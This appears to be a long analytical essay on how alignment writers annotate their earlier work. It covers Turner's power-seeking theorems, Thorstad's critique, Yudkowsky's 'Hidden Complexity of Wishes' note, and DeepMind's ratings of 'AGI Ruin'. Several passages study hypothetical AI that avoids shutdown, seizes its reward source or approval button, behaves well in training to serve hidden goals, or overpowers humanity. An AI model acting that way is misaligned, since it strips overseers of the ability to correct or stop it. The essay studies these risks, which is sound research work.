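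The same counting argument applies to shutdown if the model represents it as a single end state. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

Yet an action that gains more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour from the agent's goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a counterexample that also appears in the paper. One action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions.

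### The step from optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems alone can't support an argument about AI risk, because they don't describe the systems that developers will train. They assume an optimal agent that sees the full state of the world, but trained systems are seldom optimal and rarely see the full state. The theorems also count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one.

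In the conclusion of the preprint *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

They also drew bolder conclusions. In the same preprint, they write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner cited the theorems as a reason to distrust the whole approach of having an AI maximise an objective, because very few objectives would avoid a catastrophic result.

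After a June 2021 revision of the preprint, a critic argued with Turner online about how widely the theorems apply. The critic described a row of states that an agent can move through in only one direction, with shutdown at the end. Staying put preserves more power, but for most reward functions the optimal policy is to move on from the early states. Turner agreed that optimal behaviour can differ from power-seeking in this way, and that the paper needed to explain more clearly when its results apply. The critic also pointed out that if the ghosts in Pac-Man moved at random, the required symmetry would fail, since no policy could be certain of reaching a particular end state.

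The critic wanted people to stop citing the paper as a formal proof of a core argument for AI risk, and mentioned that a prominent sceptic had read an earlier version as formalising the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner agreed with the advice but thought it was no longer necessary for the revised paper. "At some point, you're hedging too much," he replied. Less than two years later, he added a far stronger warning than the critic had asked for.

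### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner changed his mind about what reward does to an AI system during training. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system so that it tends to score higher. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual description of this training as a search for a policy that maximises expected future reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a successful search doesn't necessarily produce a system that is trying to get reward.

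The objection concerns how training uses reward. In many common methods, the training program uses reward to decide how strongly to reinforce what the network has just done. Turner compares reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how much a network changes at each step of training. Reward can shape a network that neither represents reward nor aims for it.

Suppose developers reward a delivery robot each time a parcel reaches a doorstep. The robot might learn the goal of getting parcels to doorsteps, or just habits that usually get them there. Neither would lead it to seize the computer that issues the reward, although doing so might be the optimal policy for collecting reward.

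If this is right, we can't infer how many trained systems would seek power from how many reward functions make seeking power optimal. The theorem describes the best possible policy for each reward function, but training on that function may produce a system that behaves quite differently in new situations. The proofs still hold because they don't involve training.

The objection doesn't show that trained systems are safe, either. A system that doesn't aim for reward may still have learned some other goal for which power is useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for this by treating goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one, as a separate danger from a badly chosen reward.

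### The notes and their wording

Turner added the earliest note to the LessWrong post on 21 July 2021. The post had assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed, meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution. Turner wrote that the theorems no longer need this assumption and that the post describes version 6 of the preprint. This is a good claim-level note because it is dated, sits directly below the assumption it concerns and names the version of the paper it applies to. It was probably easy to write, since dropping the assumption made the result stronger.

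Turner later wrote that he had updated the preprint of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) with warnings based on the 2022 essay. A copy of the preprint's listing dates ten versions, and only the last, from 28 January 2023, is later than the essay, so he must have added the warnings in that version. The abstract in the listing doesn't mention them, so a person who reads only the abstract, or a search tool that stores only the abstract, will miss them.

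On 16 May 2023 Turner put a much blunter note at the top of the LessWrong post. He calls it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He says the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of reward functions, and he expects it to harm the intuitions of readers who haven't already absorbed the essay. He recommends the essay above everything else he has written on alignment, and mentions a follow-up paper that treats reward more realistically.

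The copy of the post on Turner's own website has a different, undated notice. It explains that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, calls this a misconception, and summarises in a few sentences what he thinks reward does instead. Unlike the LessWrong header, it doesn't say the technical claims are correct.

The LessWrong header separates the sound part from the unsound part, but readers have to go elsewhere to learn what is wrong. The website notice explains the mistake but could leave a newcomer thinking that the mathematics was wrong. Combining the two would take only a sentence or so.

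Neither notice marks the overstated sentences. Turner's post still says, without a note, that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and has a shutdown state. Readers must infer from the header that this holds for optimal policies under the post's assumptions and predicts little about a trained robot. The July 2021 note shows that Turner could have annotated the sentence itself.

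His verdict also varies from place to place. On his web page for the follow-up paper, he says the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly". In a footnote to the same page, he calls the updated version "at least passable" and says he is proud of the paper. He also approves of its gloomy tone about AI risk, though in a note from September 2024 he says he no longer feels so gloomy about technical alignment. These remarks are compatible, because a paper can be good work within its scope and still mislead people about its use. But a reader who saw only "practically irrelevant" would think less of the paper than one who saw only the footnote.

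The conference's page for the paper has none of the notes. It lists the title, the five authors and the original abstract. Turner and his colleagues published that version before he wrote the essay, and it is the one academics are likely to cite.

### What the retargetability paper kept

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of the 2021 paper, saved part of the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the counting argument needs only a retargetable decision-maker, not an optimal one. A decision-maker is retargetable if its choices change suitably when somebody changes a setting such as its reward function.

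Turner's informal example is a robot that must choose between cherries, an apple and a banana. Suppose it gives each fruit a different value and takes the one it values most. Whenever it would choose the cherries, swapping their value with the apple's would make it choose the apple, and swapping their value with the banana's would make it choose the banana. It therefore avoids the cherries in two-thirds of the possible assignments of values. The same is true of a robot that always takes its least valued fruit. A robot that takes the cherries whatever their value isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

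The result covers agents that settle for a good enough option, choose partly at random, or sample a few plans and take the best. It also no longer requires the agent to see the whole state of the world or to have a finite number of options. Of the 2021 paper's assumptions, optimality is the one real systems most obviously fail to meet, so removing it is a substantial improvement.

The new theorem covers trained systems only if training is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it finds much reward. Suppose the developers stop rewarding the agent for staying in the initial state and reward it only for finishing the game. Most learning algorithms of the time would have failed to find the new reward, so the change wouldn't have produced an agent that finishes the game. A better algorithm would have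 found it, so more capable training methods should be more retargetable, and the theorem should apply to them better.

The last step is still speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge. They suggest that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside its own network, and that different rewards would train different goals into it. If so, the theorem predicts that most reward settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. This argument assumes less than the old one, because the agent only has to acquire some goal that depends on the reward, not want the reward itself.

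The conference version of this paper does have a warning, in a footnote near the beginning. Turner and Tadepalli say that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals, and they cite the 2022 essay for the objection to this usage. The footnote is less memorable than the LessWrong header but more precise, because it identifies the phrase that could mislead and explains why.

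### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also found in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems don't support the use people make of them. Thorstad questions whether the proofs show that AI systems with many different goals would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but doesn't dispute the proofs themselves.

An agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure not to be caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorems also use a mild sense of power, in which an agent gains power by putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals. An agent that thought shutdown was the best outcome could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

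Thorstad also objects to the counting. An agent that meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most ways of rearranging the true moral values of these acts would favour harming her. That doesn't mean a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her. Developers don't pick reward functions by rearranging them at random, so counting the rearranged versions shows at most that developers need to use some judgement. They may still fail to instil good values, but that needs a separate argument. The objection also applies to the retargetability paper, because its theorem counts rearrangements too.

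Another objection is that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown. But then the number of states no longer matters, so being a single state doesn't make shutdown unattractive. A defender who instead accepts the result has to admit that developers could remove the threat by offering the agent Dreamland.

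The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Dreamland would need to contain a copy of every relevant future available outside it, which is easy in a game with two rooms but may be impossible if the outside is the real world. The first half is a serious problem for anyone who wants to get a probability from the theorems, because the mathematics doesn't determine which outcomes an agent would treat as different.

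Thorstad makes a point about trained systems that is close to Turner's. What a system learns to optimise internally can differ from what its developers reward during training, so it is a mistake to assume that the system has learned the optimal policy. The fact that two people reached this view separately is better evidence for the warning than Turner's change of mind alone. Thorstad's other objections go beyond Turner's notes, which concern reward and don't mention counting.

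### Whether "practically irrelevant" is too strong

Turner gives a reason to think so. On the web page for the retargetability paper, he says that its results are informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that "care about things", such as those that choose plans according to how many diamonds or paperclips will result. If training produces a system with goals of this kind, keeping its options open and staying active would help with many such goals, largely regardless of whether they match the reward function. The theorems can't show how likely training is to produce such a system, and they don't show that a particular system would have one of the goals that this behavior helps with.

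The remark is about the 2022 paper, but the candy game illustrates the same point if the numbers stand for an agent's own goals instead of training rewards. So "not evidence about what training produces" would have been a more accurate warning than "practically irrelevant to alignment", and would have given readers less reason to ignore the part Turner later developed.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow the gap in a 2023 follow-up, one of several that Thorstad cites. They accept that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its reward, and that training doesn't pick the agent's goals at random. They consider which goals are compatible with the agent's training experience, and argue that incentives to seek power are still likely under some assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all. In an online exchange with Turner, they agreed that learning one of these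 compatible goals was a strong assumption that might not hold.

These two responses also show how unevenly a warning can reach later authors. Krakovna and Kramar, writing shortly before the May 2023 header appeared, cite Turner's essay in their introduction. Krakovna had already given feedback on the original paper. Thorstad wrote 18 months after the header appeared and doesn't mention the header, the preprint's disclaimers or the essay. Thorstad's reference list gives the conference versions of both the 2021 paper and the retargetability paper. The conference page for the 2021 paper has no warning, but the retargetability paper does have the footnote, and Thorstad quotes a later passage from it.

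Two papers are too few to show how often readers miss the notes, and Thorstad may have seen them and thought them unnecessary for a critique of the theorems. But the omission affects the argument, because Thorstad asks how Turner and colleagues could defend applying their result to advanced AI but doesn't tell readers that Turner had already withdrawn much of that claim.

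## Yudkowsky's 2024 note on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

In May 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky added a note to his old essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a parable about a wish that goes wrong. Critics had used the essay as evidence that he had misjudged how hard it is to make AI safe. In the note, he complains that people were misrepresenting the essay and admits no fault. Alex Turner, by contrast, admits in his notes on the power-seeking theorems that his own post can mislead people.

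### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that they use a wheelchair and their elderly mother is inside a burning building. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so they scan a photograph of her and enter a rule that makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

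The pump multiplies the ordinary chance of each outcome by the chance that it won't trigger a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin has a 99 per cent chance of triggering a reset if it lands heads and a 1 per cent chance if it lands tails, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch rules out one bad result, and nobody can list all the bad results in advance. The user also cares about the mother's health and state of mind, and would probably sacrifice the family dog to save her but not a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepts that some finite description would cover all of a person's judgements, but thinks even the shortest one would be long.

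As a commenter pointed out under Yudkowsky's post, the conclusion is too strong for the device he describes. The pump starts from the ordinary chances, and firefighters rescue people far more often than explosions throw them clear. If a rescue has a 1 in 10 chance and an explosion 1 in a million, a rescue is still a thousand times likelier even when the pump keeps every explosion and only one rescue in a hundred. Another commenter replied that the true chances depend on physics and may not match what people consider normal. But the danger mainly comes from wishing for something very unlikely, or from pushing very hard towards a crude target. The more modest claim that a short description of a wish leaves out most of what the wisher cares about still holds.

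### Understanding, specifying and caring

By 2023, language models such as GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what their users meant. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been wrong to expect AI to lack common sense. MIRI's defenders answered that MIRI had always expected AI to understand people, and had worried about making it care.

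These two sides were discussing different claims, and there is also a third. The first is that an AI might not understand human values, and so couldn't predict what people would approve of. The second is that people might fail to specify their values in a form that a machine could use to rate outcomes. The third is that an AI might understand those values, and have a good specification available, but not care about them because training gave it other goals.

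In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett agreed that MIRI never thought AI would fail to understand values and always thought it would be hard to make AI care about them. But he said MIRI also expected it to be very hard to write down a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. An AI's private understanding of values wouldn't provide this function, because the AI could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, will rate an outcome when asked, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. He concluded that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI expected and that its researchers should be somewhat more optimistic, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people.

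Barnett has reasonable evidence for his account of the history. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He treated choosing an AI's objective and making the AI pursue it as separate problems, both needing work. A defender of MIRI replied below Barnett's post that the cauldron example was meant to show that nobody could define even a small task so that pursuing it to the limit would do no serious harm, not that an AI would misunderstand the word "fill". That is a fair account of the example, but the difficulty it describes is still one of specifying the task.

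The parable fits Barnett's category too. The pump has no mind that could misunderstand the user, and it follows exactly the rule it receives, so getting it to care isn't a problem. The mother dies because the rule was a bad description of what the user wanted.

Yudkowsky told Barnett that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. Barnett replied that he hadn't said otherwise and quoted two passages from his post to prove it. The post now opens with a note from Barnett asking readers, above all, to avoid this misreading. One person who disagreed with Barnett admitted missing an important part of his argument on first reading, so the original disclaimers evidently weren't enough.

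### Whether a specification makes alignment easier

Yudkowsky also objected to the argument Barnett did make. In a 2024 comment, he explained that the parable is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences. He suggested a figure of 13,333 bits, each equivalent to one yes-or-no answer, but said that anything between a hundred and a billion bits would be much the same problem. The parable leaves open how hard it is to get that information into the preferences.

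If an AI's preferences were set at random, the chance of getting 13,333 bits right would be 1 in 2^13,333, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Even for 100 bits, the chance would be about 1 in 10^30. Another commenter concluded that an AI would be very unlikely to acquire human values by luck even if those values were much simpler. If so, the important question is whether developers can steer what an AI comes to want, and the complexity of values adds little to the argument. Yudkowsky seems to concede this by giving such a wide range.

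Barnett answers that a language model shortens the description, because a program no longer needs to contain all of human morality if it can refer to a model that rates outcomes. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction but doesn't solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can build a language model into a system and consult it on every decision, which they can't do with a stranger on the phone. But the system still has to act on the answers. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that seeks approval from a person with a button and learns that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expects supervision to work better than that, partly because checking an AI's output tends to be easier than producing it.

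MIRI's defenders also argue that training corrects beliefs more reliably than preferences. An AI that reasons badly will make mistakes in many subjects, but one that doesn't value human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics as one that does. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct as consistently as false predictions. But this works only if good conduct in training reflects good preferences. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might behave well because it expected this to serve its goal, and it would earn the same reward as an AI with good preferences.

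A small experiment shows that following an instruction takes more than understanding it. Every week for about a year, the writer Gwern asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme. It almost always rhymed, even though ChatGPT could identify the rhyming words when he criticised it. An older, less capable model, without the same training to please users, wrote an unrhymed poem at the first attempt. ChatGPT improved during 2024 and got it right nearly half the time, so developers could reduce this fault. The experiment doesn't undermine Barnett's claim about specifying, but it is a reason not to infer from that claim that the rest of alignment is easy.

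### The note beside the text

Yudkowsky's note, initialed and dated, appears in brackets above the opening of the essay. It also appears on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, so readers on either site should see it. He writes that people are citing the essay as proof that he and MIRI expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He calls this obviously false and says the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He explains that the point is the complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument about what an AI would have to want.

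Yudkowsky is right about understanding. The essay describes the pump as "not sentient", and its main argument is about the length of a description. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, published *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in September 2013, more than ten years before the note. In an old exchange below the parable, one reader insisted that a superintelligent AI would have to know what people meant, and another answered that it would know but have no reason to care.

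Some people did need correcting, because Barnett's summary of the debate includes the claim that the essay made common sense sound very hard for AI. Yudkowsky was less fair to a commenter who wrote that the essay "has not aged well". The commenter's point was that language models both understand what people intend and largely do it. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences "were always going to know everything relevant" about human preferences, which doesn't answer the point about doing what people intend.

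His remark that the example isn't literally about AI is true but unhelpful. The essay treats the pump as a kind of genie and warns that a more intelligent genie would find plans no human would think of. When a reader called Eric objected in 2007 that people refine technology through use, Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough pump could wish for still more powerful pumps, and that trial and error couldn't control the resulting explosion of power. This is the usual argument about self-improving AI, applied to pumps. Other early readers also made the connection to AI, and one compared the ideal genie to a friendly AI that would "do for us all the work of being us".

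A later commenter therefore found it implausible to deny that the parable is about AI. A parable can be about something that never appears in it, as when Jesus compares heaven to a pearl. Yudkowsky replied that the essay "certainly bears upon AI", but by describing the task rather than the machine. That position is sensible and close to the last sentence of his note, but there would have been less to dispute if he had opened with it.

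Other people had also been using the parable to teach AI safety. In September 2023, an animated version came out as the introduction to a series on outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI an objective that matches what people want. Yudkowsky had approved slight changes to the text, but he may not have approved presenting it as being about outer alignment. When Barnett later used the term "outer alignment", Yudkowsky called it anachronistic because somebody else had coined it years after the essay. Barnett answered that he was only using it as a label for a problem the essay plainly portrays. Barnett's argument is stronger, since a later term can describe an earlier idea.

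The note also leaves out context a newcomer would want. In it, Yudkowsky denies a claim about superintelligence, but the critics' evidence comes from much weaker systems. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that everyone agrees a superintelligence would understand people, and that the dispute is about what MIRI expected before then. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark was about timing, not alignment, but it suggests he expected language skills to arrive late. Barnett guesses that MIRI therefore thought it would be too late to use those skills for safety, and quotes Bensinger admitting that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted them so early.

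Yudkowsky also doesn't name or link to anyone who misrepresented him. Barnett commented below the essay that he couldn't tell whether the note was about him. He said he didn't dispute the parable itself and had cited it only as portraying one aspect of the problem. His 2023 post largely supports this. It mentions the essay when summarising other people's views, and quotes it to argue that Yudkowsky's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person.

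The sentence about "an entire human morality" has no note, though one commenter suspected that Yudkowsky had abandoned the claim. In a later essay that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says that when he calls alignment difficult, he means getting an AI not to kill everyone, not matching human values exactly. A note on the sentence could have said whether he still believes that only a genie with all of a person's values is safe. That would have told readers more about his current views than denying something the essay didn't say.

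### Correcting a misreading or revising a position

An author who writes "I never meant that" may be correcting readers or retreating from a claim that has failed, and readers can't tell which from the words alone. Yudkowsky could put his note at the top of his own page, while Barnett could reply only in the comments. The commenter who rejected the note's account of the parable also said that adding such clarifications is "usually the job of an editor". An editor could have asked Yudkowsky for evidence from before the dispute and put a link to Barnett's reply beside the note.

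Readers can check some of this themselves because the essay and the early comments are still online. The older evidence supports Yudkowsky on understanding, so that part of the note is a correction. It doesn't support his suggestion that choosing a pump keeps AI out of the example. The evidence on specifying is mixed because the parable portrays the difficulty vividly but doesn't predict how long it will last.

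Turner wrote an essay against excusing wrong claims as sloppy wording. His example is the statement in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise its reward. A friend told him that the authors had meant something narrower about training. Turner objects that readers who believe the printed words end up with the same false belief whatever the authors meant, and that a dishonest writer could use the same excuse just as easily. He wants writers who have been unclear to clarify what they meant without mainly blaming the reader. Yudkowsky does clarify, but he puts all the blame on other people.

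That standard is a little harsh for an essay from 2007. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that authors can't prevent every misreading, especially one that arises from a debate years later. Yudkowsky couldn't have prevented a misunderstanding about language models that didn't exist yet. By 2024, though, he knew what had confused people and could have said which parts of his essay were easy to misread.

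Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, suggests leaving the author's intention out of such arguments. A critic can say "this reads to me as saying X" instead of "the author meant X", and then discuss X. Barnett similarly told Yudkowsky that he was responding to the written words "rather than what was in your head at the time". The advice would have helped with much of this dispute, because people can discuss whether language models make values easier to specify without interpreting a parable.

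But Barnett also asked whether MIRI's researchers should change their minds, and that depends on what they used to believe. Intention matters when people judge a forecaster's record. It also matters in law, as a commenter replied to Sotala, because courts often resolve an unclear passage by asking what its drafters intended. Some legal scholars look instead for the meaning the public would have given the words when they were written. That meaning is easier to check for Yudkowsky's essay, because some of its first readers left comments, and they took the genie to be an AI.

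## "AGI Ruin" assessed claim by claim at DeepMind

Critics of Yudkowsky's parable had to argue about what he was claiming before they could assess whether he was right. His later "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, is easier to assess in parts. It makes 43 numbered claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that developers who build AGI with anything like current methods will almost certainly kill everyone. That August, eight researchers at the AI company DeepMind published their ratings of the claims.

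### The numbered claims

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI host a later version of the list. He sets out the problem in claims 1 to 9, arguing that AI won't stop at human ability and that a capable enough system that didn't care about people could overpower them. In claim 3, which covers what he considers the main source of danger, he argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to try again after a failure with a system that capable.

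Claims 10 to 36 are mostly about why technical methods fall short. For example, safety training on weak systems may not carry over to dangerous ones, and training a system towards a goal may not give it that goal. The last seven claims are criticisms of the AI safety field.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful and useful AGI that had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible. With a textbook from 100 years in the future, he says, researchers could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

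Yudkowsky chose a list because readers have different reasons for thinking they would survive AGI, and each wants their own reason answered first. Numbering the claims also lets critics reject claim 6 without addressing claim 16.

### Eight sets of ratings

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, ran the survey and published it as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Eight members of the alignment team rated each claim on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle, and could add comments. Krakovna left out their names and sorted the eight ratings of each claim from most to least favourable, so a column does not show one person's answers. Each claim has between zero and five comments.

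Claim 23, that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, was among the most widely accepted. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A consequentialist agent chooses actions for their results, and Yudkowsky says corrigibility goes against this reasoning because an agent can't get results once it has been switched off. All three commenters agreed or mostly agreed, but each had a reservation. One thought developers could avoid building systems that reason this way about everything. Another rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's further view, that all AI tends towards pure consequentialism. The third called the claim misleading.

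The team split over claim 17, that developers can train only an AI system's outward behavior and have no general way to put a particular property inside the system or check that it is there. Of the five people who commented, one agreed, two mostly agreed and two mostly disagreed. Both dissenters thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might provide a way. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what developers know how to do now, while the dissenters were describing what developers might learn to do. The two sides may have disagreed less about the claim than about how fast interpretability would improve.

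Claim 6 was one of the four that the team disagreed with most. Yudkowsky says that whoever first has AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large task that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Of the five who commented, one mostly agreed, two chose "unclear" and two disagreed. The team accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a small group must do it with a single act. One person suggested using AI to explain the risks, improve regulation and speed up alignment research. In an interview a few months later, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* (2023), Krakovna called launching an AGI to stop other people's "very risky and bad".

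If the team had reported only that it rejected the list, readers would not have learned that most members accepted claim 2, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. A favourable verdict would have hidden the team's opposition to the strategy that Yudkowsky thinks follows. Which claims researchers accept affects what they work on. Krakovna's suggestions for the team's work included interpretability and cooperation between AI developers, and cooperation makes little sense for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI.

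Krakovna rejected claim 6, but in AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at about 10 per cent.

Even a rating for each claim can hide a disagreement. Two people mostly agreed with claim 14, that some problems may not appear until an AI is already dangerous, but both added that researchers could study similar problems safely beforehand, which makes the claim a much weaker reason to worry. Krakovna noticed this pattern across the survey and wrote that two scores would have been better, one for whether a claim is true and one for how much it adds to the risk.

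Some of the eight also rated Krakovna's short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. Her summary of claim 4 is that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. The full claim is that restraint by the leading developers would delay the danger but not remove it, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. A person could reasonably reject the summary and accept the full claim.

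### Christiano's reply in prose

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already replied to the list in June. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gives 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees, for example, that AI could disempower humanity abruptly and that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of revision.

Because Christiano responds in prose, he can accept one part of a claim and reject another. In his first disagreement, about the "first critical try", he accepts that developers must get alignment right on that try but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two ideas. Two of the DeepMind raters referred to this passage when they marked claim 3 "mostly agree" but misleading, a distinction the five-point scale couldn't have expressed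 without the comment.

The accusation is a little unfair. Under claim 3 of the list, Yudkowsky says developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Under claim 13, he discusses producing problems in the laboratory before they would otherwise arise, though he doubts researchers would foresee all the important ones. His actual disagreement with Christiano is about how much researchers would learn from such experiments.

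Christiano also objects to Yudkowsky's confidence in some claims without calling them false. For instance, he thinks it plausible that developers can't train a powerful system just by imitating human thought, but says this isn't obvious. He thinks Yudkowsky often has good arguments but asserts much more than they support, which matters because "AGI Ruin" concludes that doom is nearly certain.

Christiano's reply is harder to use as a set of notes than the DeepMind survey. He mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and identifies only four of Yudkowsky's claims by number. Several of his points are about Yudkowsky's understanding of research or record of predictions, which may affect how far to trust Yudkowsky but don't show which claims fail. A reader who wants to know what Christiano thinks of claim 17 has to search the whole reply and may have to guess, while a reader of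 the survey can go straight to that number.

### When one claim depends on another

In the DeepMind comments, people often rated a claim on the assumption that an earlier one was true. Claim 4 is that the world can't refrain from building AGI, and claim 5 is that building only weak AI isn't enough. One person agreed with claim 5 "assuming #4". Claim 8 is that an AI able to solve the problems we want solved will also be able to solve ones we don't, and the only comment on it is "Agree (conditional on #5)". But the team was divided on both 4 and 5. Of the five people who commented on claim 5, two agreed and three disagreed. A conditional "agree" counts as support for claim 8 even if the person who gave it thinks claim 5 is false.

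Raters objected to the idea of a pivotal act, or made their agreement depend on how it was defined, in comments on claims 6, 7, 9, 11 and 30. Someone who counted these objections separately might conclude that Yudkowsky had made five mistakes, when the raters were mostly disputing one premise.

If that premise fails, some of the claims that depend on it can still be true. Claim 9 is that the builders of a safe AGI would have to run it when it was capable of killing everybody. That could accurately describe an AGI built for a pivotal act. But if people can end the danger by cooperating, nobody needs to build one, and the claim matters less. Anyone annotating claim 9 should therefore note that its importance depends on claim 6.

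Krakovna sorted the ratings, so readers can't tell from the table whether the same people accepted each claim. If seven of the eight people accept each of five claims, seven accept the whole set when the same person rejects all five, but only three do when a different person rejects each one. The sorted table would look the same in both cases. Krakovna could have given each person a fixed column while keeping the raters anonymous, although colleagues might then have guessed who was who.

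A reader who is 90 per cent confident in each of five independent claims should be only 59 per cent confident that all five are true. Christiano makes this kind of objection to Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems can't keep one another in check, calling the argument "a conjunction that fails if either step fails". But it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of all 43 claims, because many of them are objections to particular plans, and if one objection is wrong, that saves at most one plan.

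Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, gave a related reason for not answering Yudkowsky point by point. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah calls Yudkowsky's position "a very deep worldview". Whenever he argues against one part of it, he feels that another part implies Yudkowsky meant something different. Shah accepts Yudkowsky's case that AI could plausibly develop misaligned goals but doesn't see how it shows that this is extremely likely.

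Shah was giving his own opinion, not DeepMind's. He expects developers to see many problems in advance, but he doesn't take much comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because people can still oversee them. His view resembles many of the 2022 comments, in which people accepted a danger but not Yudkowsky's certainty about it. Those comments are unsigned, so readers can't tell whether he was one of the eight or whether he has changed his mind.

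The eight were also a small part of the field. They worked for a company building AI, and some of the claims were about the value of work like theirs. Two of the eight declined to judge claim 38, that the field isn't making progress on the lethal problems. Krakovna shared a blank template and hoped other groups would repeat the survey, but in a later comment she wrote that none seemed to have done so.

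### Later versions and later verdicts

In the same comment, Krakovna guessed that the 2022 ratings still roughly described her team's views, perhaps with a shift towards disagreement, but she hadn't asked them again. She had become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. She also found language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their level of ability, which is relevant to claim 23. These updates appear below the survey, but the ratings in it have not changed.

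Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered the ratings one by one. His colleague Rob Bensinger restated the case as ten points in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), because the original list was long and focused on technical problems rather than "the basics". The restatement may help newcomers, but they can't look up its ten points in the DeepMind survey, which covers the original 43 claims.

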